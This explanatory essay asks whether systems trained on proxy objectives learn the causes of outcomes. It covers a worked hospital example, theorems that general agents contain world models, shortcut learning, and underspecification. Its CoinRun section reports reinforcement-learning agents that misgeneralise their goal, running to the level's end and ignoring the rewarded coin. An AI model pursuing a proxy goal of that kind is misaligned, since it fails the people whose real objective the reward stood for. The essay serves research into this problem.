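# Whether representations trained on proxy objectives capture what causes outcomes

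## What it means for a representation to track the causes of an outcome

A machine-learning system is trained to improve a number, such as its prediction error, its score in a game or the grade its answers receive. People rarely want that number for its own sake. As it trains, the system forms an internal summary of its inputs, which it uses to produce its outputs. That summary may capture what causes the result people do want, or only something that happened to occur with that result in the training data.

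According to *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026), much current work assumes that a system that predicts its observations well enough will thereby pick up the causal structure behind them. This work ranges from models that simulate their surroundings to language models that predict the next word. Liu disputes the assumption, and much of the disagreement depends on what "pick up" means.

### The terms, in one example

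Suppose a system reads hospital files and predicts which patients have a certain infection, which half of them do. Each file records whether the patient was exposed to someone infectious, and exposure matches infection status in 90% of patients. Staff also stamp the files of patients in the isolation ward, and the presence or absence of a stamp matches infection status in 95% of patients. Exposure causes infection, while the stamp is only a consequence of infection. Among infected patients, those with a recorded exposure are no more likely to have a stamp than those without one, and the same is true among healthy patients. Infection is usually called the label, exposure the causal feature, and the stamp a shortcut.

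A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that a system learns to improve, such as the share of past files it classifies correctly. The outcome is the result people care about, such as infected patients getting treatment and healthy ones going home, at this hospital and at others. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of proxies, including test scores for education and step counts for health. Some of Neth's proxies measure part of what people value, while others measure something different that correlates with it. Accuracy on past files is closer to the second kind, because the hospital cares about future patients and expects accuracy on past files to go along with good results for them.

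A representation is the internal state a system computes from its inputs and uses to produce its outputs. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, write it as a function from a large input, such as the pixels of an image, to a short list of numbers. For the hospital system, the list might have one entry for the stamp and one for exposure, or just one for the stamp.

The causal structure behind an outcome consists of which variables influence it and how it would change if someone changed them. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside rather than observing it. Marking a healthy patient's file "infected" makes nobody ill, but keeping infectious visitors out of a ward lowers the number of infections. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) states the difference formally: a probabilistic model specifies how often each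 combination of values occurs, and a causal model also specifies what would occur under every intervention.

The frequencies alone do not determine the causal structure. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a toy world in which the label is drawn first and both features are derived from it, so neither feature causes the label. With error rates of 10% and 5%, that world produces exactly the same table of frequencies as the hospital, so no score computed on the files could distinguish the two.

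A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets later. An example would be a second hospital that stamps its files at random, so that the stamp matches the patient's condition only half the time. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy. A system that follows the stamp has no regret at the first hospital. At the second, it is right 50% of the time, while the best policy, which uses exposure, is right 90% of the time, so the system's regret is 40 percentage points.

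Aliasing means giving the same internal state to two situations that call for different actions. A self-driving car does this if its internal state is the same at a red light and a green one. A representation that encodes only the stamp doesn't distinguish exposed from unexposed patients who have the same stamp. This doesn't reduce accuracy at the first hospital, where the stamp determines the best answer whether or not a patient was exposed. At the second hospital it is aliasing, because the best answer also depends on exposure.

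A probe is a small model trained to predict a given feature from a system's internal state. For example, a probe could use the hospital system's internal numbers to predict whether the patient was exposed.

### What the proxy gives a reason to encode

At the first hospital, the stamp and the exposure record agree on 86% of files, and where they agree they are almost always right. On the other 14%, the stamp is right about 68% of the time. Following the stamp on every file is therefore the most accurate rule, at 95%. Adding information about exposure would not change any of its answers, so using accuracy as a proxy does not reward a system for encoding the cause.

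Log loss is another common proxy. The system assigns a probability instead of giving a verdict, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true answer. With logarithms to base 2, the lowest average penalty a system can reach equals the uncertainty that remains about the label, in bits. The stamp alone reduces that uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.286. Adding exposure reduces it to 0.171, because the system can then assign a probability of 99.4% where the two features agree and 68% where they conflict, instead of 95% in every case. Under log loss, then, there is a fairly large reason to encode the cause.

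| What the representation holds | Best accuracy, first hospital | Uncertainty left, first hospital | Accuracy at second hospital, old rule | Accuracy at second hospital, refitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp only | 95% | 0.286 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Exposure only | 90% | 0.469 bits | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 95% | 0.171 bits | 50% | 90% |

The system in the bottom row, trained on log loss, has exposure in its representation, and exposure affects every probability it gives, but it still leans towards the stamp whenever the two features conflict. At the second hospital, its verdicts are no better than a coin toss. Its probabilities are worse than answering 50% to everything, with an average penalty of about 1.14 bits compared with 1 bit.

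Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern when the proxy was squared error. Their stable feature was wrong 25% of the time everywhere, while the shortcut was wrong 10% or 20% of the time in training. The best predictor used both features, but its predicted label always matched the shortcut. Trained networks behave similarly on this kind of task. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label better than shape did, then reversed the colours for the test. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy before the reversal and 17.1% after it. A network given only grey images scored about 73% both times.

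### Encoded, used and sufficient

People who say that a system "has learned" the cause of an outcome may mean that the representation contains the causal feature, that the system relies on that feature, or that the representation is good enough for making good decisions. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A feature is encoded if it can be read from the representation. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, distinguish between encoding a feature, which means the representation shares information with it, and decoding it, which means at least one probe in a given family recovers it to within a set error. Their example is a representation that stores only the square of a number. It carries information about the number, but no probe can recover the sign, and the best guess at the number itself is no better than one made without the representation.

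Shared information is also weak evidence that a representation tracks a cause. In the hospital files, the stamp and exposure occur together so often that a probe for exposure would be right 86% of the time on a representation that encodes only the stamp. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes more generally that a probe may be detecting a correlate of the feature it is meant to find.

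A feature is used if changing it in the representation changes the output. Su and Zhang give a two-line proof that a feature can be readable without being used. In their example, the representation holds two independent numbers, and the output depends only on the second. A probe can read the first perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite similar evidence from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. An object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it. A model still cannot use a property that is impossible in principle to extract from its representations, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out.

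Whether a system counts as using a feature can depend on where the feature changes. Su and Zhang define use by an intervention on the feature in the world. Taken literally, this means a system that reads only the stamp would count as using exposure, because exposing patients makes more of them ill and staff then stamp more files. Such a system would flag 86% of deliberately exposed patients and 14% of those kept from exposure. The test Su and Zhang recommend avoids this problem by holding other factors fixed while the feature changes.

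Sufficiency concerns what a representation makes possible, regardless of how the system currently uses it. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines a representation as sufficient for the best policy if it never merges, or aliases, two situations in which that policy acts differently. One of the paper's examples has four states and an objective that rewards a representation for being informative about the next state. A representation that merged two states requiring opposite actions maximized that objective, but the best policy built on it earned half the available reward.

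In the hospital example, a representation that contains both features is sufficient at either site, and one that contains only the stamp is sufficient for accurate verdicts at the first. If the representation contains exposure, refitting the final step on a modest number of labelled files from the second hospital could be enough to reach 90%, but no refitting of that step will help if exposure is missing.

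### The choice of proxy

In the hospital example, two proxies computed on the same files require different representations, and a system can do as well as possible on either. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) generalizes this. For a fixed distribution of data, the loss determines the best answer to each input, and a representation must distinguish any two inputs whose unique best answers differ. It may merge the rest. For example, two inputs with a 55% and a 95% chance of a positive label have the same most likely label, so a system scored on accuracy can treat them as identical, while a system scored on log loss must give them different probabilities.

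Sevetlidis then trained networks on artificial data in which the chance of a positive label took ten values, five on each side of one half. Some networks learned to output the verdict and others the probability. Probes recovered the correct side almost perfectly from all of them. When the representation was narrow, probes identified the exact value 21% of the time after verdict training, about the rate expected from knowing only the side, and 48% of the time after probability training. With a wider representation, these figures rose to 37% and 58%. The wider verdict-trained networks had kept detail that their objective did not require, so the lack of a reason to encode something does not guarantee that a network will leave it out.

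Log loss rewards encoding the cause, but a trained network may still fail to encode it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that networks can favour a feature more than its predictive value justifies because the feature is easy to extract. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) finds that training on cross-entropy (another name for log loss) can favour a shortcut even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly. The proxy determines the best attainable score and the information needed to attain it, but whether the representation captures that information also depends on the network and how it learns.

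### Four views

Researchers have drawn four broad conclusions about trained systems. Richens and Everitt argue that broad competence requires a causal model, because an agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned at least an approximate one. Others hold that a system can succeed with a wrong representation, because systems with quite different internals can earn the same score. A third group holds that a representation keeps only what its objective rewards, so they look to the proxy to explain a missing cause. Finally, there is evidence that a system can learn the right structure and then not use it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes language models whose internal states indicate the correct direction of cause and effect much more often than their yes-or-no answers do.

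## The view that broad competence requires a causal model

The idea that a competent system must contain a model of whatever it deals with predates modern machine learning. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove it for regulators, meaning anything that keeps an outcome steady while its surroundings change. Their theorem is much weaker than the title suggests. Since 2024, several papers have proved stronger results, showing that if an agent does well across enough situations, an observer could work out from its choices how its environment responds to interventions.

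### The good regulator theorem

Suppose a device, the regulator, opens and closes shutters to control a room's temperature. The weather is the system, the shutter positions are the regulator's actions and the indoor temperature is the outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, is as low as possible.

Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a device that, in some weather, sometimes takes an action that leads to one temperature and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability towards whichever temperature is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the device is not optimal. An optimal device may therefore take several actions in the same weather only if they all lead to the same temperature. It can drop all but one of these actions without losing anything, which leaves a rule that assigns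 one action to each state of the weather. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows such a rule, and they call this being a model of the system.

They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense. A device that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good shutters is just as successful without following a fixed rule. They described such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

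A more serious problem is that the rule may assign the same action to every condition. If an insulated shutter keeps the room at 18 degrees in all weather, the best device leaves it closed, and its behaviour carries no information about the weather. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcome is good, so a device that held the room at a constant 50 degrees would count as a perfect regulator.

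Richens and Everitt remark that "some imagination is needed" to get the usual lesson from the good regulator theorem itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version in which every good regulator does have a model, but the model may be trivial, and it depends on how an observer chooses to interpret the system. A more informative result requires considering an agent whose best action depends on the situation.

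### Bets that reveal a causal model

Richens and Everitt do this by changing the environment and asking what the agent would do. They describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its utility, which it tries to maximise. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe. The remaining variables make up the environment, and some may be hidden from the agent.

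The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or swapping yes and no. Such a change makes sense whatever the causal graph is, so one can describe it without knowing the graph. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with known probabilities.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on the value of a variable X and wins if it guesses correctly. X is normally 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, but with probability 1 − q someone sets it to 0. The agent knows q but not whether anyone has intervened. X is therefore 1 with probability 0.8q, so the best bet is 1 while 0.8q exceeds one half, and it switches to 0 when q falls below 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 can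 vary q, see the agent switch at 0.625, and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The same method separates causes from correlates. Suppose an agent in the previous section's hospital bets on whether a patient is infected without seeing the file. If staff deliberately expose every patient, 90% become infected. If they prevent all exposure, 10% do. An observer can recover both figures from the points at which the agent switches its bets, and because the figures differ, exposure must affect infection. Stamping every file, or none, leaves the infection rate at 50%, so the stamp does not affect infection. In Kamath and colleagues' toy world, where infection comes first, changing the exposure record would also leave the rate at 50%. An agent that bets well under all these interventions must therefore treat the two worlds differently.

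Richens and Everitt's Theorem 1 generalises this. Given the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, one can recover the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, including hidden ones. The theorem assumes that no single policy is best for every possible environment, which rules out cases like the insulated shutter, and that the decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. It holds for "almost all" environments, since exceptions need finely tuned parameters. In one exception, a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so it never affects the best decision.

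Theorem 2 replaces optimal policies with policies whose regret is at most δ. In the betting example, the two bets' chances of winning differ by |1.6q − 1|. An agent allowed a regret of 0.02 may choose either bet while that difference is at most 0.02, which holds for q between 0.6125 and 0.6375. An observer who sees the agent switch in that range will estimate the probability of X as between 0.784 and 0.816. With an allowed regret of 0.04, the estimate could be from 0.769 to 0.833. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error, and Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows linearly whenever regret is small. The recovered graph may also omit weak causal links.

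They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under such interventions. In simulations with two hidden binary variables, they recovered causal models using only the agents' policies, the utility function and a list of which variables existed.

### From changed environments to varied goals

The requirement that a decision not change the environment suits diagnosis and other prediction tasks, but it excludes a robot that moves objects. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions change the environment. The environment's dynamics stay fixed, and the agent's goals vary.

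In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. In one example, a robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. Its first move shows which option it treats as more likely to succeed. An observer can estimate a single transition's probability by posing many such choices about it.

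The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate. Richens and colleagues then bound the error in a transition with true probability P by

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8 and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for an agent that succeeds half as often. Long goals can therefore reveal an accurate model even when the agent often fails. In experiments, Richens and colleagues found that the average error fell with goal depth at about the predicted rate, and they recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions.

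The bound is uninformative at n = 1. A second theorem shows that even perfect performance on goals about only the next state puts no useful limit on what the transition probabilities could be. An agent that handles only these goals needs to know just which action gives the better chance of success, so it would choose the same action whether the chances were 80% and 30% or 60% and 50%.

These results assume a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, its result holds only if δ is below 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.5 could meet the competence requirement by tossing a coin at every choice between two options, and nothing could be learned from those choices.

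Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.8, and an agent can aim for either a run of successes or a single failure. Seven successes in a row have a probability of 0.210, slightly more than the 0.2 for a failure, while eight have a probability of 0.168. An optimal agent therefore chooses the run if it requires seven successes and the failure if the run requires eight. These two choices alone place the success probability between 0.797 and 0.812.

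His result for partial observation looks stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so after the first choice the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It only needs to know which of the two outcomes is more probable. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden states, and a time penalty might also make the theorem false. We therefore learn little from the extension about whether an agent keeps track of a hidden situation as events unfold.

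### Average performance

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes a different requirement. The earlier theorems require the agent's regret to be limited on every shift or every goal, whereas Nayebi's require this only on average over a specified collection of tasks, and allow the agent to randomise.

In his tasks, the agent bets on how often an action will lead from one state to another. For example, the action might be pushing a door from the corridor, and the next state the door being open. With its first move, the agent bets either that at most k of n attempts will succeed or that more than k will. It cannot change the bet later, and must then make the n attempts. There is a task like this for every k from 0 to n, and for every combination of starting state, action and next state.

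If the true probability of success is 0.8, the chance of eight or more successes in n = 10 attempts is about 68%, and the chance of nine or more is about 38%. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than k" successes for k from 0 to 7 and on "at most k" from 8 upwards. Nayebi's estimator counts the bets on "more than k", subtracts one half and divides by n, which gives 0.75. With 400 attempts, it gives 0.799.

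To allow for mistakes, he measures regret as a fraction of the best achievable success rate. If one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the agent takes the other, it wins 25% instead of 75%, so its regret is two thirds. Mistakes on nearly even bets cost very little, and regret cannot rule them out. Nayebi therefore picks a margin γ between 0 and one half and separates the bets whose winning chance is at least γ away from one half from the rest. On the clear bets, low regret limits how often the agent is wrong. The unclear ones occur only for k close to the expected number of successes, and as n grows they make up a shrinking share of all the bets. Adding the two sources of error gives an average error in the recovered transition probabilities of at most

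t/√n + r/c + O(1/n),

where r is the average regret, t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The last term stands for leftovers that shrink in proportion to 1/n. For γ = 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c is two thirds. An average regret of 0.02 then gives the following values.

| Attempts per bet (n) | t/√n | r/c | Sum of the two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.03 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
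| 400 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With the constants in Nayebi's proof, the leftover terms come to just under 0.01 at n = 400. At n = 1 the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. More attempts shrink the first term, but the second can never fall below the regret, because c is always less than 1.

An average error of 0.12 may be worse than it sounds. In an environment with 100 states, the probabilities of moving from a given state to each possible next state average 0.01, so guessing zero every time would give an average error of only 0.01. An agent can do well on the bets in the same way. Suppose each action leads with certainty to a single next state. For the other 99 states, the number of successes is always zero, so "at most k" is always right. An agent that bets "at most k" every time and then wanders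 until it has made its attempts has an average regret just under 0.01, half the amount in the table, but the model recovered from it assigns probability zero to every transition.

Nayebi's bound therefore guarantees a useful model only if the average regret is small compared with one divided by the number of states, or if the evaluation concentrates on transitions that actually happen. The requirement in Richens and colleagues' theorem excludes this agent, because the agent fails completely at goals that a perfect agent would always achieve. Nayebi recognises the general problem, and for his theorems on partial observation he assumes that the tests include enough clear cases on both sides.

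### Hidden states and memory

When an agent sees only part of its situation, it may need to remember what it has seen. Classical results show that the best policy can rely on a belief state, a probability distribution over the situations consistent with the agent's observations so far. They do not show that a good agent must keep a belief state or anything like it, and Nayebi asks what such an agent must keep.

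His tests now concern observations. Each specifies a sequence of actions and an event, and the agent bets on whether the event will occur if it takes those actions. Low average regret implies that the agent mostly picks the right side of the clear bets. If half the bets are clear at γ = 0.25 and the average regret is 0.02, the agent puts at most 6% of its probability on the wrong side of the clear ones.

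An agent can know which side to bet on without knowing the probability. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the agent's future depends on a hidden coin, biased towards the same side in both but by different amounts. The best bet is the same for every test, so even a perfect agent's bets cannot show which environment it is in. To recover probabilities, he lets the agent choose between betting on the event and taking lottery tickets with various known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.02, his bound on the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is 0.0425, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2.

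The theorem closest to the question of representations concerns aliasing. Suppose an agent works at both hospitals described earlier and has seen enough to tell which one it is in. It then receives a file with a stamp and no recorded exposure. Such a patient has a 68% chance of being infected at the first hospital and a 10% chance at the second, where the stamps are random. If the agent's memory is in the same state at both hospitals, it has to bet the same way at both. Betting "healthy" is the best bet at the second hospital, but at the first it wins only 32% of the time, while betting "infected" wins 68%, so the regret there is 53%. The average regret over the two hospitals is 26%, and betting "infected" or randomising does no better.

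Nayebi proves the general version. When two histories call for opposite bets with a margin of at least γ, merging them into one internal state produces an average regret of at least c/2. Total regret is then at least c/2 multiplied by how often the evaluation includes such pairs together with a test that separates them. An agent with lower regret than that cannot be merging them all. The result applies to any internal state through which the agent's decisions pass, whatever its architecture, so it constrains the representation more directly than a method for inferring probabilities from behaviour.

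He also derives a result about whether successful systems can differ internally. If two agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero, and neither keeps any distinction that the clear bets do not require, their memories must sort histories into the same groups. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, the wider networks that Sevetlidis trained to give verdicts kept detail that their objective did not require.

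### The kind of causal knowledge recovered

Richens and Everitt recover the effects of intervening on any variable that influences the utility. Nayebi recovers less, because his transition probabilities generally don't show how parts of the same state affect one another, such as whether exposure affects infection when the state includes both. They do specify what each action would do, if choosing an action counts as an intervention.

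Neither kind of knowledge settles counterfactual questions about what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with two models that amount to the following machines. Each contains a hidden coin that lands heads half the time. In the first machine, the light comes on whenever the coin lands heads, and the agent's switch does nothing. In the second, the light comes on for heads if the agent leaves the switch alone and for tails if the agent presses it. In both machines, the light comes on half the time whether or not the agent presses the switch. If the agent left the switch alone and the light came on, the coin must have landed heads. Had the agent pressed the switch, the light would still have come on in the first machine but not in the second. An agent could therefore be perfect at every one of Nayebi's bets and have no basis for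 telling the machines apart.

### How far the theorems reach

Each of these results assumes an agent that already does well on a large and carefully chosen set of problems, and shows what its behaviour must contain. How much the results imply about a particular trained system depends on whether that system meets the assumption.

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent knows which shift has occurred and adapts its policy to it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a new treatment, and who has to make good decisions there without a period of trial and error. In the betting example, an agent that didn't know q could not switch at the right point. Richens and Everitt argue that assuming this knowledge only strengthens their result, since adapting to unknown shifts is harder and must require at least as much understanding. That is correct for agents that do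 adapt. But a classifier that receives only a patient's file cannot adjust when the stamps become random. It cannot keep its regret low across all the shifts, so the theorem implies nothing about its internals.

The set of shifts is also very large. It includes all local interventions, and all mixtures of them, on every environment variable, even those the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but their theorems do not cover that case.

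The goals in the later papers are just as demanding. Few people would ask a robot to bet on whether more than 319 of 400 pushes will open a door, and a robot that succeeds at ordinary tasks may not succeed at that one. Nayebi puts the number of goals that Richens and colleagues' proof needs at about n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 100 states, 10 actions and n = 400, that is about 40 million. The agent has to be good at these goals, though it need not have trained on all of them. This is plausible for a system that can carry out any instruction, but much less so for one that has only been shown to succeed at a few kinds of task.

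The theorems also don't show that an agent represents or uses a causal model internally. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer with the whole policy could answer the same questions. In the betting example, the policy could be a table that lists a bet for each value of q. An observer can calculate 0.8 from the row where the bets change, but no entry holds that number, and nothing in the agent uses it to predict anything. The theorems leave open whether a probe would find the probability in a network's internal state, or whether changing it there would change the output. Richens and Everitt do cite one experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers could read the board position from the model's internal state, and when they altered it there, the predicted moves changed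 to match. Their theorem would not have guaranteed that result.

Nayebi's aliasing result avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns the internal state itself. But it covers only the distinctions that the tests require. He writes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

### An agent trained on one narrow proxy

The goals set for the stamp-following system at the first hospital never test the relevant distinction. Its proxy is accuracy on one kind of question, under one distribution of patients, with no steps after the prediction. None of the theorems rules out the system succeeding there without information about exposure. The theorems therefore give no reason to treat even a very high score on such a proxy as evidence that the system has learned what causes infection.

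The theorems are more useful in the other direction. Under Richens and Everitt's assumptions, if an adequate causal model cannot be recovered from a system's behaviour, the system must have high regret under some intervention. Randomising the stamps is one such intervention for the stamp-following system. A developer who suspects that a model has learned a shortcut therefore knows that a test exists that would reveal it. However, the theorems do not identify the intervention or show whether it will ever occur in use.

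Even a very good learning algorithm, trained on the first hospital's files alone, cannot reliably produce a system that adapts to every shift. Those files fit more than one causal graph, and no algorithm can reliably recover the right one without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the learning problem. They argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but add that the incentive doesn't help if the training data cannot identify the model. Whether training on many tasks produces such models in practice is a question for experiments.

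Nayebi's approach can still be applied to a narrow proxy by asking which distinctions the proxy tests. Accuracy at the first hospital is like a single even bet on each patient, and exposure never changes which side is better. Log loss is closer to his bets against a lottery. If an agent can choose between betting that a stamped patient is infected and taking a lottery ticket with an 80% chance of winning, it should bet when the file records an exposure (a 99.4% chance of infection) and take the ticket when it does not (68%). The agent has to distinguish the two cases to choose correctly in both, but it only needs to know that exposure changes the odds. An agent in the world where infection comes first would make the same choices.

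## The view that success leaves the representation free to be wrong

The theorems in the previous section apply only to agents that do well in a very wide range of situations, and most systems face much narrower tests. A score depends only on a system's outputs on the test inputs, so a system that relies on the cause of an outcome can get the same score as one that relies on something that accompanies the outcome. Researchers who stress this point treat good performance as weak evidence about a representation. Some also argue that ordinary training tends to produce bad representations.

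### Shortcuts and underspecification

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many failures of this kind in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the shapes by location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere.

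Two other rules would have worked equally well in training: classifying by shape, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Researchers usually test a network on examples set aside at random from the same data, and all three rules pass that test. Which one a network learns depends partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, and they note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

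They also describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

A system might learn a shortcut for two reasons. In the hospital example from the first section, the stamp predicts infection better than exposure does, so the most accurate rule on the training files has to use the stamp. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. If the stamp and the exposure record instead agreed on every training file, a system could follow either one with the same accuracy, and nothing in the files would favour exposure. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure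 underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data.

D'Amour and colleagues trained predictors repeatedly with the same procedure, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. Predictors with equivalent ordinary scores differed on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary score does not cover. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. If the conflict between accuracy and causal structure were the whole problem, the predictors should have failed in the same way.

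Underspecification is in one way easier to fix than a structural failure. A system that relies on the right feature can score as well as one that doesn't, so developers who find a way to require that feature need not lose any accuracy. Fixing a structural failure would reduce accuracy, at least on the original data.

Since 2020, researchers have found similar failures in agents that pursue goals. They have also found large internal differences between networks with the same outputs. Liu has argued that prediction favours the wrong representation, but the evidence for that claim has serious problems.

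### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, but by default it puts the coin at the far right of every one. An agent can therefore succeed by running right, even if the coin has no influence on what it does.

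In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents learn from such levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, during training, but it could be anywhere the agent could reach in the test. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

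Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the failure arose because reaching the coin and reaching the end always coincided in the training levels.

A success rate alone can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a simple program that chose at random between different ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it, so theirs may not have been completely indifferent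 to it.

How often the agents failed depended heavily on where the coin had been in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably in the test, and larger percentages improved reliability further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then varied how far the coin could be from the end. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect it wherever it was.

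The 2% result is surprising because an agent that always ran right would lose at most 2% of the available reward in training, yet this small difference was enough to change what the agent learned. The same remedy worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer worked every time. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

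The agents in these experiments had two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. Both learned from the same reward, and training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Across 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To compare the two outputs, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. They found that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through.

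These results concern the features the agent used. Its internal state may still have encoded the coin's position without that information affecting its moves. Some image classifiers, for example, start using a neglected feature when only their last layer is retrained. The experiments do show that a policy can earn high reward on thousands of varied levels even when its moves depend little on the source of the reward.

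### Identical pictures from different networks

Moving the stars and moons reveals that a network is using the location rule. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, wanted to compare networks whose outputs match on every input, so they used small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel gives all of its outputs. The activity of each internal unit across all the pixels is also a picture, which makes the whole computation easy to inspect.

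Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a user 15 pictures and let the user choose one or more as parents. It then randomly altered the networks that produced them to make the next generation. Users could publish a result for others to continue. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent standard layered network. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull image by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. After 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image, the second network produced a picture they describe as effectively identical.

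The two networks were very different inside. The Picbreeder network established left-right symmetry in its early layers and kept it, with separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network built the picture from irregular patches, and its symmetry appeared only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights in each network. In the Picbreeder skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. Changing the trained network's weights distorted the skull in ways that broke its symmetry and had no evident meaning. Kumar and colleagues found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple.

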